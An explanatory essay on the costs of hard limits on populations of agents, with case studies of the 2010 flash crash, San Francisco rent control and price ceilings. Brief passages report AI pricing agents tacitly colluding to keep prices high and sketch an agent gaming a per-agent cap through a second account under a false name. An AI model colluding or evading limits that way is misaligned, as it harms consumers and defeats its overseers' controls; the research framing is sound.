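# The costs of hard limits on populations of autonomous agents

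## What hard limits on agents are and what they can cost

A hard limit is a rule that forbids or blocks every action beyond a fixed line, however valuable the action. Cities set hard limits when they cap rents, stock exchanges when they stop trading after prices fall by a set percentage, and companies when they let an AI system run programs only on a machine with no internet connection. Regulators and operators often adopt such rules because many people, firms or programs, each acting independently, can together do damage that none of them planned. The rules are simple to state and often simple to check, but they also stop some actions that would have done much good and no harm, and those they constrain look for ways around them. A charge or penalty can sometimes prevent the same harm with fewer drawbacks.

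### Agents and the harms that arise among them

An agent is a person or thing that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a tenant, a bank, a program that trades shares or an AI system that books travel for its owner. AI researchers usually use the word more narrowly. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, reserve it for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but concede that the line between AI agents and other AI systems is not always clear. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe systems that take a general instruction, such as to earn a sum of money on a retail platform, and then form and carry out a plan that involves dealing with others. Such a system resembles the agent in economics textbooks, since its developers build it to achieve objectives with the actions and information available. Hadfield and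 Koh warn against relying on this resemblance, because developers cannot be sure which objective a trained system pursues, and small differences between human and machine behaviour can grow when many agents respond to one another. Lessons drawn from human agents, such as landlords, are therefore only hypotheses about AI agents.

A population of agents is a set of agents that share a market, network or platform and make decisions separately. Populations of software agents can grow very fast because developers can easily copy a trained AI system and, as Hammond and colleagues note, spread the cost of training it over millions of instances. This growth matters for any rule that relies on counting agents.

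Emergent harm is harm that arises from the interaction of many agents, whether or not any one of them intends it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that testing agents one at a time cannot predict it.

In a famous case from the US stock market, on 6 May 2010 a mutual fund set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, apparently to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Regulators later named this sale as the main trigger of that day's flash crash, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. After a minute in which 10,000 contracts changed hands, for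 example, it would sell 900. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, at first bought what the fund was selling, but about ten minutes later they began to sell heavily. They also passed contracts back and forth, trading over 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. All this counted as volume, so the fund's program sold even faster, a loop that The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) described.

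The market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Commenting on the official report in *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, wrote that there was "no one culprit". How much blame the fast traders deserve is still disputed. Hammond and colleagues cite later studies which concluded that the traders' programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Neither explanation depends on any trader having wanted a crash.

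High prices can arise in the same unplanned way. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market, with two sellers in the basic version. Their competitive benchmark was the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. The programs exchanged no messages and had no instructions to cooperate, but by trial and error they settled on prices well above the benchmark and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. Retaliation kept prices high. When one program cut its price, a spell of low prices followed before both drifted back to the old level. With three or four sellers the effect was weaker but still substantial. The learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which leaves some doubt about how soon the effect would matter in a real shop.

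Newer pricing agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and their results depend on how they are set up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents which set one price per round using a full record of past prices, including the rival's, could keep prices high against copies of themselves, even where the cheaper seller takes every customer. Agents that used summaries of their own profits and occasionally chose a spread of possible prices moved towards the competitive level. An inspector who looked only at the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

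### Limits and the alternatives to them

An incentive-based rule leaves an action open but changes what the agent gets from it, through a charge, penalty, deposit or reward. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes both incentives and hard limits for future markets in which AI agents trade with one another. One proposed charge is for adding entries to a database that many agents share. An agent that fills the database with near-copies of existing entries makes searches less accurate and more expensive for everybody else, so it would pay a fee on each submission, high if 95% of the material is redundant and low if it is new. The paper also suggests that an agent hand over a bond before taking on a high-stakes task, and lose it if an independent overseer finds malice or negligence. The proposed hard limits include automatic halts and restrictions on the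 data an agent can reach. Incentives and hard limits can also be combined, so that a burst of suspicious activity might lead to higher transaction costs or a cap on requests for particular agents, and at worst a pause for the whole market.

Four kinds of hard limit recur in housing, finance and computing. A price cap forbids prices above a set level, as rent control does for flats. A halt stops everyone temporarily. The best-known example is the circuit breaker, which automatically pauses trading when prices move by a set amount. After the 2010 crash, the SEC, the US securities regulator, explained that a pause in a single stock would give the market a chance to attract more buyers and sellers and establish a reasonable price before trading resumed. A rate limit caps how many actions an agent may take in a given time, such as orders to an exchange, papers sent to an archive or increases in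 the price of petrol. An action restriction forbids a type of action, or every action not on a permitted list. Examples include bans on collusion and the sandbox, a closed environment in which an AI agent can reach few or no outside systems.

### Making an act impossible and punishing it afterwards

Any of these limits needs a mechanism to uphold it, and computer scientists who study interacting programs distinguish two, regimentation and enforcement. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) describes regimentation as making a violation impossible, for instance by controlling the channel through which agents communicate or reach a resource. Enforcement lets the violation happen, then detects it and responds. Locked station gates regiment the purchase of tickets, while inspectors on a railway with open platforms enforce it. Fines may need a further sanction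 for people who don't pay them. In the example in *Governing Governance* (2017), the guard throws such passengers off the train.

On 6 May 2010 the futures exchange briefly imposed a hard limit on trading. Lee, Cheng and Koh (2011) describe an automatic five-second pause that came exactly when the contract reached its lowest price. Traders could enter orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none of them.

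Regimentation prevents violations, so no one has to detect them, but someone must be able to build the barrier, and the barrier allows no exceptions. *Governing Governance* gives the example of a driver who ought to break the speed limit in an emergency but can't because the car cannot exceed it. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) identifies the loss of autonomy as the method's drawback. Criado and Such add that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible.

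*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) treats sanctions as a way to encourage future compliance. They only work on violators who are caught, and monitoring is expensive, which is why traffic authorities install only a few speed detectors at critical spots. In one set of simulations by Criado and Such, with up to 500 agents, a conventional monitor with a 60% chance of observing any given action detected 49% of violations. Their own program, which infers unobserved actions from the ones it observes, detected 72%. If a fine of 10 reaches half of all violators, a violator pays 5 on average, and an agent that considers only averages will commit any violation worth more than that.

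This distinction is separate from the one between limits and incentives. A rent ceiling is a hard limit because it forbids every rent above a set level, but if the only penalty is an occasional fine, landlords can weigh the fine against the extra rent, much as they would a tax. A ban with no enforcement is weaker still. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found that a written prohibition alone did not reliably reduce collusion among language-model agents.

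### Three kinds of cost

Efficiency loss is the value of worthwhile actions that a rule prevents, delays or gives to the wrong agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar measure, the "price of fairness", from economic work on dividing resources. It is the gap between the greatest welfare a group could reach and the welfare it reaches under a fair division. Similarly, if V* is the most value that agents could obtain without passing the safe level, and V is what they obtain under the rule, the efficiency loss is V* − V. For a sandbox, the loss can be nearly all of V*. *Virtual Agent Economies* calls a fully sealed agent economy "useless" because its value lies in dealings with the outside world. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues address the difficulty that any channel through which agents could do something useful could also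 let harm out.

Gaming a rule means changing behaviour to satisfy or exploit its wording while defeating its purpose. For example, a seller can keep the listed price within a price cap and add a compulsory handling fee. Because of this risk, Tomašev and colleagues recommend that operators hide the details of their monitoring from the agents.

Displacement is the movement of an activity or harm to a time, place, product or agent that the rule does not cover. Black markets are the standard example. Criado and Such observe that the authorities cannot watch the sales, though they can sometimes detect the money laundering that goes with them. Displacement between connected markets can be very quick. According to Chilton, the trouble in futures in 2010 reached other trading venues within minutes because traders who profit from price differences between markets moved to those venues. Halting trading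 at only one venue would probably also send traders to others.

A limit's effects depend on whether it binds, meaning that it rules out something agents would otherwise have done. A rent ceiling of $2,000 does not bind on a flat that would let for $1,500. US stock markets had circuit breakers in May 2010, but these did not halt trading when stocks lost a trillion dollars in value, because the Dow Jones index did not fall far enough to trigger them. At its lowest, the index was 9.16% below the previous day's close, according to the SEC. A non-binding limit has no direct cost or benefit, but it may still change conduct if agents expect to reach it or treat it as a target.

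### Two agents and ten safe actions

Suppose that agents A and B each want to take 10 actions. An action is worth 9 to A and 1 to B. If they take more than 10 actions in total, a resource they share begins to fail. The operator can do nothing, cap each agent at 5 actions, or charge 2 per action. With the charge, A gains 7 per action and takes all 10, while B would lose 1 per action and takes none.

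| Rule | Actions by A | Actions by B | Value of the actions | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 10 | 100 | H |
| Cap of 5 each | 5 | 5 | 50 | none |
| Charge of 2 per action | 10 | 0 | 90 | none |

The operator receives the 20 that A pays, so it is not a loss. The cap's efficiency loss is therefore 90 − 50 = 40. All of it comes from who acts, because both rules result in 10 actions but the cap replaces five of A's, worth 9 each, with five of B's, worth 1 each. If B wanted only 3 actions, the cap would bind only A, two safe actions would go unused, and the value would drop to 48. B still has reason to prefer the cap, which leaves it with 5, while the charge leaves it with nothing unless the operator shares some of the proceeds.

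Whether either rule is worth having depends on H, the harm from the ten extra actions. With no rule, the result is 100 − H. The charge improves on that when H exceeds 10, but the cap does so only when H exceeds 50. If H is 30, for example, the charge is better than no rule and the cap is worse.

The charge does better in this example partly because every action does equal harm and the charge is set at a suitable level. If A's actions were much more dangerous than B's, ten of them might be far from safe, and a flat charge would leave all the activity to the more dangerous agent. Any charge between 1 and 9 works here, but at 0.5 the agents take all 20 actions, and at 10 neither acts. An operator who doesn't know what the actions are worth can still set a cap of 5.

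The example also assumes that actions are counted honestly. If A registers a second account under a false name, the cap allows A 10 actions and B 5, for an unsafe total of 15. Some evasion does no damage. If A secretly used B's allowance instead, the total would stay at 10 and the value would rise to 90. A false name does not help A avoid the charge, which is 2 per action whichever account pays, so A would have to hide the actions themselves. When anyone can copy the software, a cap per agent depends heavily on identifying each agent correctly, and Tomašev and colleagues would require every AI agent to carry a permanent cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner.

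Judging a real limit requires the same two comparisons as the cap in the example, one with no rule and one with a feasible alternative. Prevented harm counts as a benefit in both, so a halt that stops a crash may be well worth having even if it also blocks thousands of sensible trades. Feasibility matters because a perfect charge looks better on paper than almost any cap, but perfect charges are hard to achieve. Tomašev and colleagues, who favour charges, concede that reliable estimates of the costs and risks of a complex task are not always available in advance.

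## A ceiling below the market price: rent control in San Francisco

Rent control constrains two groups of agents, landlords and tenants. Its supporters want to protect tenants from rent increases that no single landlord causes, since rents rise across a whole city when many households compete for few flats. In 1994 San Francisco extended its rent ceiling to some buildings but not to similar ones, which let economists trace who gained, who lost and how landlords responded.

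### A binding ceiling in a simple market

Suppose tenants in a small city want Q = 100 − P flats at a rent of P, and landlords offer Q = P. Without a ceiling, the rent settles at 50, and landlords let 50 flats. The average flat is then worth 75 to its tenant and costs its landlord 25 to provide. The surplus averages 50 per flat, for a total of 2,500.

The city now caps the rent at 30. Landlords offer only 30 flats, while 70 tenants want one. If the flats go to the 30 tenants willing to pay most, the average flat is worth 85 to its tenant and costs its landlord 15, so the surplus is 30 × (85 − 15) = 2,100. The missing 400 is the surplus from the 20 lettings that no longer happen.

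The flats may not go to the tenants who value them most, however. Someone who values a flat at 35 and someone who values it at 95 will both pay 30, so the rent doesn't separate them. If landlords pick at random from the 70, the average flat is worth only 65 to its tenant and the surplus drops to 30 × 50 = 1,500. This misallocation costs 600, more than the lost lettings do.

| Rule | Flats let | Tenants' gain | Landlords' gain | Total surplus |
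|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 50 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| Ceiling of 30, keenest tenants served | 30 | 1,650 | 450 | 2,100 |
| Ceiling of 30, tenants picked at random | 30 | 1,050 | 450 | 1,500 |

Compared with having no ceiling, landlords lose 800 however the flats are allocated. Tenants as a group gain 400 if the flats go to the tenants who want them most, but lose 200 if the flats are allocated at random.

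Misallocation matters most, relative to undersupply, when the ceiling is mild. With a ceiling set d below the free rent of 50, the lost lettings cost d² and random selection costs a further d × (50 − d). At a ceiling of 49 these costs are 1 and 49, and they become equal only at a ceiling of 25. *The Social Costs of Rent Control Revisited* (Glaeser, 1996) makes the general point that misallocation always outweighs undersupply for a small enough cut in rents. This is because the first lettings to disappear are barely worth making, whereas random selection immediately gives some flats to people who hardly want them. Purely random selection is an extreme assumption, though, since keen tenants search harder and queue longer, which improves the match but uses up time and money.

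### The 1994 extension

Unlike the ceiling in the example, San Francisco's limits only the yearly increase during a tenancy. When a tenant leaves, the landlord can charge the next one the market rent. The ceiling therefore holds a tenant's rent below the market only once market rents have risen faster than the cap allows. This misallocates housing because people stay put to keep a low rent. Brookings' *What does economic evidence tell us about the effects of rent control?* gives the example of parents who remain in a family-sized flat after their children have left, while young families squeeze into studios.

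The city's first law, in 1979, capped annual rent increases at 7%. The cap fell to 4% in 1984 and to 60% of inflation in 1992, so with inflation at 3% a landlord could raise the rent by only 1.8%. Lawmakers exempted new buildings to avoid discouraging construction. They also exempted buildings of up to four flats with an owner living in one of them, believing that small landlords were less driven by profit. Businesses exploited this second exemption by buying small buildings and selling a small share to a resident, who then counted as the live-in owner. In November 1994 voters narrowly abolished the owner-occupier exemption, but the cap still covered only buildings from 1979 or earlier.

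A tenant in a small building from 1978 thus gained rent control, while a tenant in a similar building from 1981 did not. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. They traced the addresses of 44,502 tenants who lived in small buildings from 1900–1979 at the end of 1993, and of 1,861 who lived in small buildings from 1980–1990. They then measured how far the two groups diverged after the law changed, comparing tenants who lived in the same postcode and had moved in the same year. Before 1994 the groups had followed similar paths. The results were much the same when the researchers limited the older buildings to those from 1960–1979, which makes it less likely that the differences arose because much older houses attract different people.

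### Tenants who stayed and landlords who left

Rent control kept people in their homes. In 2000–2004, about 18% of tenants without rent control still lived at their 1993 address. Rent control raised that share by 3.5 percentage points, or roughly a fifth, and raised the share still living anywhere in San Francisco by 4.5 points. Because the second effect is at least as large as the first, Diamond and colleagues conclude that many of those who stayed in their flats would otherwise have left the city rather than moved within it. The effects appeared larger for Black and Hispanic tenants, but the researchers inferred ethnicity from names and addresses, and the sample of Black tenants was small.

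The paper suggests that misallocation may therefore have mattered less than preventing unwanted moves. This is only partly convincing, because a flat kept by someone who would otherwise have left the city is still unavailable to a newcomer who might value it more. Whether that is a drawback of the law or its purpose depends on how much weight one gives to current residents.

Some tenants had less protection than the law appeared to offer. Rent control reduced the chance of staying by about 11 percentage points for tenants aged 40 to 65 who had lived at their address for under four years in the areas where house prices rose fastest. Landlords in those areas had the most to gain from a vacancy. They could legally evict a tenant to move in themselves, evict everyone to take a building off the rental market, or pay a tenant to leave. A tenant who accepted a payment kept some of the value of the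 cheap rent, which an evicted tenant lost.

The larger response was to take flats out of the controlled market. Some landlords converted buildings to condominiums, in which residents own their flats, or to tenancies in common, in which they own the building jointly. Others demolished their buildings and built new ones, which were exempt. By the late 2000s, the affected buildings had fewer renters than they would have had without the law, by about 15% of the number in the early 1990s. The reduction in renters living in flats still under control was about 25%.

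With only 892 newer buildings for comparison, the 95% confidence interval around the 15% fall runs from about zero to 29%. The evidence on conversions is much stronger. Rent control made a building 7.9 percentage points more likely to become a condominium or tenancy in common, give or take little more than one point. The increase was larger where prices were rising fast (10 points) than elsewhere (5.8 points), as one would expect if landlords were escaping the ceiling where it cost them most. A companion paper, *Who Pays for Rent Control?* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019), found that corporate landlords withdrew more of their rental housing than individual owners did, so the burden of lower rents fell more on the "mom and pop" landlords whom the 1979 exemption had sought to spare.

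The homes taken out of the controlled market did not stand empty. Owners replaced over half of the missing renters, and the estimated 6% fall in the total number of residents was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. But people who could not afford to buy had fewer flats to choose from. Diamond and colleagues also compared where the residents of 2015 had lived five years earlier. Those in the affected buildings came from neighbourhoods with incomes 2.8% higher. If the whole difference came from the 15.3% of properties that landlords had converted or rebuilt, the newcomers there had incomes about 18% higher (2.8 ÷ 0.153). This figure is rough, since it uses neighbourhood averages in place of people's own incomes.

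### The effect on rents across the city

A smaller rental stock should push up rents for everyone looking for a flat, but a comparison of old and new buildings cannot measure this. If scarcity raises market rents by 5%, new tenants pay 5% more in both kinds of building, so the increase cancels out in the comparison. Diamond and colleagues therefore say only that the law "likely" raised rents in the long run.

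According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Diamond works, the researchers used a model of how tenants choose where to live and how the market responds when supply shrinks. They estimated that the total rental stock fell by about 5% and that later renters paid about 5% more than they would have without the extension. The tenants of 1994 each saved between $2,300 and $6,600 a year, for a total of $2.9 billion by 2010, while later renters paid an extra $2.9 billion over the same period. The match is a coincidence, and the estimate for later renters depends on the model, unlike the count of conversions. Still, the estimates suggest that much of what sitting tenants gained came from later renters rather than landlords. Most of those renters had no vote in 1994 because they had not yet moved to the city.

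### Flats in the wrong hands in New York

The San Francisco research covers lost supply far more fully than the question of who should have had the flats. Misallocation is hard to observe because nobody knows what each tenant would have chosen in a free market. In *The Misallocation of Housing Under Rent Control*, Glaeser and Luttmer (2003) therefore compared groups of tenants, using the housing that different demographic groups occupy in places without rent control to estimate how New York's flats would be divided if rents were uncontrolled.

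Suppose that outside New York, families with children rent two more rooms than retired couples do. If the gap in New York is only one room, some retired couples there are probably keeping space that families would have outbid them for. Glaeser and Luttmer found that a substantial and statistically significant share of New York's apartments had gone to the wrong groups in this sense. In a 1997 draft of the paper, they put the cost at $200 per apartment a year.

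The method assumes that groups differ in their tastes in New York much as they do elsewhere. If retired New Yorkers are unusually attached to large flats, it will count that preference as misallocation. But it detects only mismatches between groups, so the $200 leaves out part of the cost. If one of two similar families has a flat beside its workplace, while the other commutes for an hour and would pay far more for that flat, the group averages don't reveal the mismatch.

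Misallocation can also occur without private landlords. Nearly a third of Hong Kong's residents live in public housing at regulated rents. Using census data, Ho, Hong and colleagues (2025) found in *Housing Expenditure and Misallocation in a Rent Regulated City* that higher-income tenants occupied a growing share of this housing between 2006 and 2016. A public landlord has no reason to convert its units to condominiums, but tenants still have a reason to keep a low rent after their incomes rise.

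### How far the results generalise

San Francisco is one city with one set of rules, so its results may not hold elsewhere. The widest survey of research on rent control, Kholodilin's *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research* (2024), covers 112 empirical studies, according to California YIMBY's *A Comprehensive Study of Rent Control* (2024). It found that controlled rents generally fall, as intended. It also found less housing supply, higher rents in uncontrolled flats, poorer quality in controlled ones and fewer moves between homes, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *New Review Spotlights the Unintended Consequences of Rent Control* (2024).

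Of the 16 studies on rental supply covered in the IEA's *Rent control effects through the lens of empirical research*, 12 found a reduction, three found no effect and one found an increase. The IEA is a free-market think tank and the home builders have an obvious interest, but the direction of the count is hard to dispute. The count is harder to interpret, because the studies range from Glasgow in 1968–1975 to Berlin in 2018–2021 and a strict freeze gets the same weight as a loose cap. It also doesn't settle whether rent control is worthwhile. Kholodilin himself argues in *Rent Control* (2024) that a ceiling makes sense only if its benefits exceed its costs, which requires adding up all the effects and not just listing them.

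Evidence from Catalonia is more favourable. *Effectiveness of Rent Controls* (2026), which examines the region's 2024 rent control, describes two studies of an earlier Catalan cap, both based on all rental contracts registered from 2016 to 2022. Both found that the cap lowered rents, and one found no effect on supply. A few years may be too short to detect a slow withdrawal of rental housing like the one in San Francisco, but the finding shows that a ceiling does not automatically reduce supply.

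The design of rent control laws probably explains some of the variation. The Urban Institute's *Rent Control* (2019) argues that lawmakers can tailor a ceiling so that it does not constrain supply. But a feature that protects one kind of supply can encourage landlords to remove another. San Francisco exempted new buildings to encourage construction, which also rewarded landlords for demolishing old ones. USC's *Rent Matters* (2018), which is more favorable to rent control, likewise attributes the loss of units to landlords' use of loopholes.

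The experience of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggests that rent control does harm even when its loopholes are closed. The city's ordinance tightly restricted the removal of flats from the rental market and kept controlled rents at least 40% below those of nearby uncontrolled homes. Landlords who could neither leave the market nor raise the rent had little reason to spend money on repairs. After the state's voters ended rent control in 1994, the value of formerly controlled properties rose by 45%, and neighbouring properties that had never been controlled gained value too. Brookings, citing work by Autor, Palmer and Pathak, puts the total gain by 2004 at $2 billion, of which $1.7 billion came from the indirect effect on neighbourhoods. Not all of this was a gain to society, because property values rose partly as a result of higher rents, which were a loss to the tenants who paid them.

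### Insurance for sitting tenants

The best argument for the ceiling is that it reduces tenants' risk, which the simple market model leaves out. Suppose a tenant's rent next year is equally likely to be $1,500 or $2,500 a month. The average is $2,000, but the tenant might prefer a certain $2,100, because a rent of $2,500 would mean leaving a job, a school and friends. Certainty would then be worth at least $100 a month to the tenant, a benefit that is missing from a calculation of surplus at a known rent. A tenant with few local ties can move somewhere cheaper when the rent rises, but a tenant of 20 years would have to give up much of what made the place worth living in.

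Private companies generally do not sell insurance against rent increases. One likely reason is that rents in a city rise together, so an insurer there would face claims from all its customers at once. Rent control makes landlords provide this insurance. San Francisco's tenants seem to have valued it, since older people and those already settled at their address used it most. But landlords received no premium for providing it, and those who could stop often did.

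Diamond and colleagues suggest that the public could pay for the insurance instead, through government subsidies or tax credits. If a tenant's rent rose from $2,000 to $2,600, for example, the government might cover $450 of the increase. Under this incentive-based rule, the landlord would receive the full market rent and so would have no reason to convert the building.

A subsidy also has drawbacks. In the simple market, the city could lower the rent tenants pay from 50 to 40 by imposing a ceiling of 40 or by paying 20 towards every flat. The ceiling leaves 40 flats on the market and reduces the surplus by 100 if the keenest tenants get them, or by 500 if selection is random. With the subsidy, landlords receive 60 and let 60 flats, and the surplus falls by 100 because the last ten flats cost more to provide than they are worth to their tenants. But taxpayers must pay 20 × 60 = 1,200, half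 of which goes to landlords as higher rents. Raising taxes also does some economic damage. If that damage exceeds a third of the revenue, the subsidy is worse than the ceiling, even when the ceiling allocates flats at random. If the ceiling somehow served the keenest tenants, any damage from taxes would make the subsidy worse.

Insurance that paid only sitting tenants, and only after a large rise, would cost less than a subsidy on every flat, but it would be open to abuse. A tenant with full cover has no reason to resist an increase, and could agree to a higher rent on paper and split the payment with the landlord. The government could tie payments to average rents in the area, which no single landlord controls, but the payments would then fall short for a tenant whose rent rose faster than the average. Payments that stopped when a tenant moved would discourage moving, as rent control does.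 If payments continued after a move, the government would need to set a time limit and a maximum rent.

Diamond and colleagues leave the design of such a scheme to future research. The political obstacle may be as serious as the technical ones. Matching the $2.9 billion that San Francisco's tenants saved between 1994 and 2010 would have taken about $170 million a year from public budgets, an expense visible to every taxpayer. The rent ceiling cost the city's budget far less, and much of its cost fell on people who had not yet moved to the city.

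## A ceiling above the market price: credit cards and trading programs

San Francisco's rent ceiling caused losses by holding rents below the market level. A ceiling above the market price, called non-binding, can also affect prices, although according to *When Do Price Ceilings Matter?*, an extract from a W. W. Norton economics textbook, only binding ceilings do. Credit-card issuers in the 1980s appear to have used non-binding ceilings to keep interest rates high. In laboratory auctions, non-binding ceilings pushed prices down, even when the traders were programs that bid at random.

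### A shared target for credit-card issuers

Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. They must settle on a similar high price, which is hard if they cannot discuss it. A bank that raises its card rate from 15% to 19%, hoping others will follow, loses customers if they stop at 16%. A legal ceiling of 18% makes it easier to settle on a rate, because every bank knows the ceiling and knows that no rival can exceed it. Economists call such an obvious common choice a focal point.

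Even with a target, each bank may gain by undercutting the rest. Suppose two banks share $100 million of card debt equally, and funding and defaults cost them 13% of the debt each year. At the competitive rate of 15%, each bank earns 2% of $50 million, or $1 million a year. At the ceiling of 18%, each earns $2.5 million. If one bank cuts its rate to 17% and wins $80 million of the debt, it earns $3.2 million that year, but the other then retaliates and both return to 15%. Over three years, the bank that cut its rate earns $5.2 million (3.2 + 1 + 1), compared with $7.5 million if both had stayed at the ceiling.

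With five banks, however, each earns more over three years by cutting its rate than by staying at the ceiling, even though all five know the target. Each earns only $1 million a year at the ceiling and $0.4 million at 15%, so over three years a cut that wins $80 million of debt yields $4 million, compared with $3 million for staying at the ceiling.

Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, looked for this behaviour among US credit card issuers in the 1980s, when state law capped the rates of most of them. They reported in a 2001 draft that well over half charged exactly the maximum. This alone is weak evidence of collusion, because the ceiling may be binding. A bank that charges an 18% maximum may have costs that would otherwise lead it to charge 20%.

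Their statistical model therefore allows for both possibilities. It compares the ceiling with the rate an issuer would have chosen on its own, given its costs and market. If that rate is 20%, the ceiling explains the match, but if it is 15%, collusion is the more likely explanation. Nobody can observe the rate a bank would have chosen, so the method is better at estimating how common collusion was than at identifying the banks involved. Knittel and Stango concluded that tacit collusion at non-binding ceilings was prevalent in the early 1980s and became harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as the card market became national.

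The draft also reports that collusion was more common where a few issuers dominated a state, as the example of two and five banks would suggest, and less common where the ceiling was higher, since a high target leaves more room for a profitable cut. Collusion was more likely where costs were high, but this is harder to interpret because high costs also make a ceiling bind. If the model underestimated some banks' costs, it would misclassify constrained banks as colluding. Entry patterns support the model's classification. More new issuers entered markets where it detected collusion, and fewer entered where it indicated that the ceiling was binding, which is consistent with a binding ceiling reducing profits.

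### Fruit, medicines and petrol

Other goods show a similar pattern. *The Impact of Maximum Markup Regulation on Prices* examines the repeal of a limit on wholesale and retail markups that had covered all but five kinds of fresh fruit and vegetables. Prices of the covered products fell significantly after the repeal, compared with prices of the five exempt ones. This is consistent with wholesalers having used the maximum markup as a target.

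*The Price Effect of Drug Price Ceilings*, which uses weekly prices of more than 4,500 products at a pharmacy chain, found that ceilings held down the prices of some drugs but raised those of about 5% of nationally controlled ones, by 10% on average. The increases were most prominent in lower-income regions, where a national ceiling is probably furthest above the local price. In the credit-card market, however, higher ceilings made collusion less likely, so something besides collusion may be raising drug prices. Buyers who don't know what a drug costs to make may assume that the official maximum is a fair price.

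*When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets*, a blog post, quotes a study of weekly petrol prices in eight cities in eastern Canada between 1999 and 2007. Price ceilings in the Atlantic provinces were associated with higher prices, compared with cities in Ontario and Quebec. The researchers could not confirm collusion without data from individual firms. Governments also tend to cap prices that are already high or rising, so the ceilings may not have caused the higher prices. The study used a type of statistical correction meant to address this problem, but such corrections rest on assumptions that are hard to check.

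### Laboratory sellers who ignored the target

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets each seller's costs and so knows whether a ceiling binds. *Price ceilings as focal points?* (Hinloopen and Normann, 2009) compared markets with and without a price ceiling. Prices were lower with the ceiling and closely matched the competitive benchmark.

In *Collusion through price ceilings?*, Engelmann and Müller (2011) suspected that earlier experiments had given collusion too little chance. They designed their markets to make a focal-point effect as likely as possible, but did not find one. Collusion was as unlikely with a ceiling as without it, and prices were again fairly close to the benchmark. They suggest that economists may need to reinterpret the field studies.

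These experiments are good evidence that a ceiling does not create collusion by itself, but weaker evidence against the account of the credit-card market. If the laboratory sellers' only problem had been settling on a price, the ceiling would have helped them collude. It did not, so the more likely obstacle was the temptation to undercut, as with the five banks. Card issuers faced the same rivals for years and had more to lose from a price war.

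Sellers may also have common prices to aim for in markets without a ceiling. Lewis (2015), in *Odd Prices at Retail Gasoline Stations*, found that US petrol prices were higher and changed less often in places where more stations used prices ending in odd digits, particularly 5 and 9. A legal maximum may add little where sellers already have such a convention.

### Auctions in which ceilings lowered prices

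The opposite effect appeared in double auctions, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asks, and they trade when a bid meets an ask. Isaac and Plott (1981), in *Price Controls and the Behavior of Auction Markets*, ran twelve exploratory experiments with various price controls. Smith and Williams (1981), in *On Nonbinding Price Controls in a Competitive Market*, then tested non-binding controls. Their reason was practical, as commodity exchanges often forbid trades more than a set distance from the previous day's closing price, and trading frequently occurs close to those limits.

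In one of Smith and Williams's experiments, people traded for four periods with a price floor 5 points below the equilibrium price (the price at which supply matches demand), then four with a ceiling 5 points above it, then four with no control. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, summarize the results of this and similar experiments. Under a ceiling, prices began below equilibrium and climbed towards it during each trading period. The effect was stronger when the ceiling was closer to equilibrium. When the experimenters removed a ceiling, prices briefly rose above its old level. Once a market had settled at equilibrium, a ceiling above that price had no effect.

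Traders still achieved nearly 100% of the possible gains from trade under the ceiling, but lower prices moved some of those gains from sellers to buyers. Isaac and Plott, and Smith and Williams, suspected that bargaining lowered prices, because a ceiling forces sellers to open with lower asks and buyers respond with lower bids.

### Programs that bid at random

Gode and Sunder tested whether the effect requires bargaining. They replaced the people with programs that bid and ask at random but never trade at a loss. These programs have no memory and do not respond to the ceiling, earlier trades or one another.

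Suppose a seller with a cost of 40 asks a random price between 40 and 200, with every price equally likely, so its average ask is 120. A buyer who values the good at 160 bids between 0 and 160 in the same way, so its average bid is 80. If the auction rejects every bid and ask above a cap of 105, the remaining asks fall between 40 and 105 and average 72.5, while the remaining bids average 52.5.

Suppose the two programs keep drawing new prices until the bid is at least as high as the ask, and then trade halfway between the two. A cap of 105 lowers their average price from 100 to 72.5, even though the cap is above the old average. This happens because the cap rules out deals at high prices but none at low ones. The pair also needs about 12 attempts on average to trade, up from three or four. If the auction reduced bids above the cap to 105 instead of rejecting them, the average price would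 be about 83.

Gode and Sunder simulated whole markets with the costs and values that Smith and Williams had given to people. The equilibrium price was 46.5 and the ceiling was 47. In some versions each program could trade several units, and in others only one. The last version added more programs whose values were too low or whose costs were too high to trade at the equilibrium price. Each cell of the table gives the average price, followed by efficiency, the share of possible gains that the traders achieved.

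| Simulated market | No ceiling | Ceiling, higher bids rejected | Ceiling, higher bids lowered to 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several units per trader | 46.45; 99.9% | 45.01; 99.9% | 45.67; 100.0% |
| One unit per trader | 46.45; 98.1% | 45.63; 96.2% | 46.07; 99.5% |
| One unit, more high-cost sellers and low-value buyers | 46.55; 97.4% | 45.71; 96.3% | 46.01; 99.1% |

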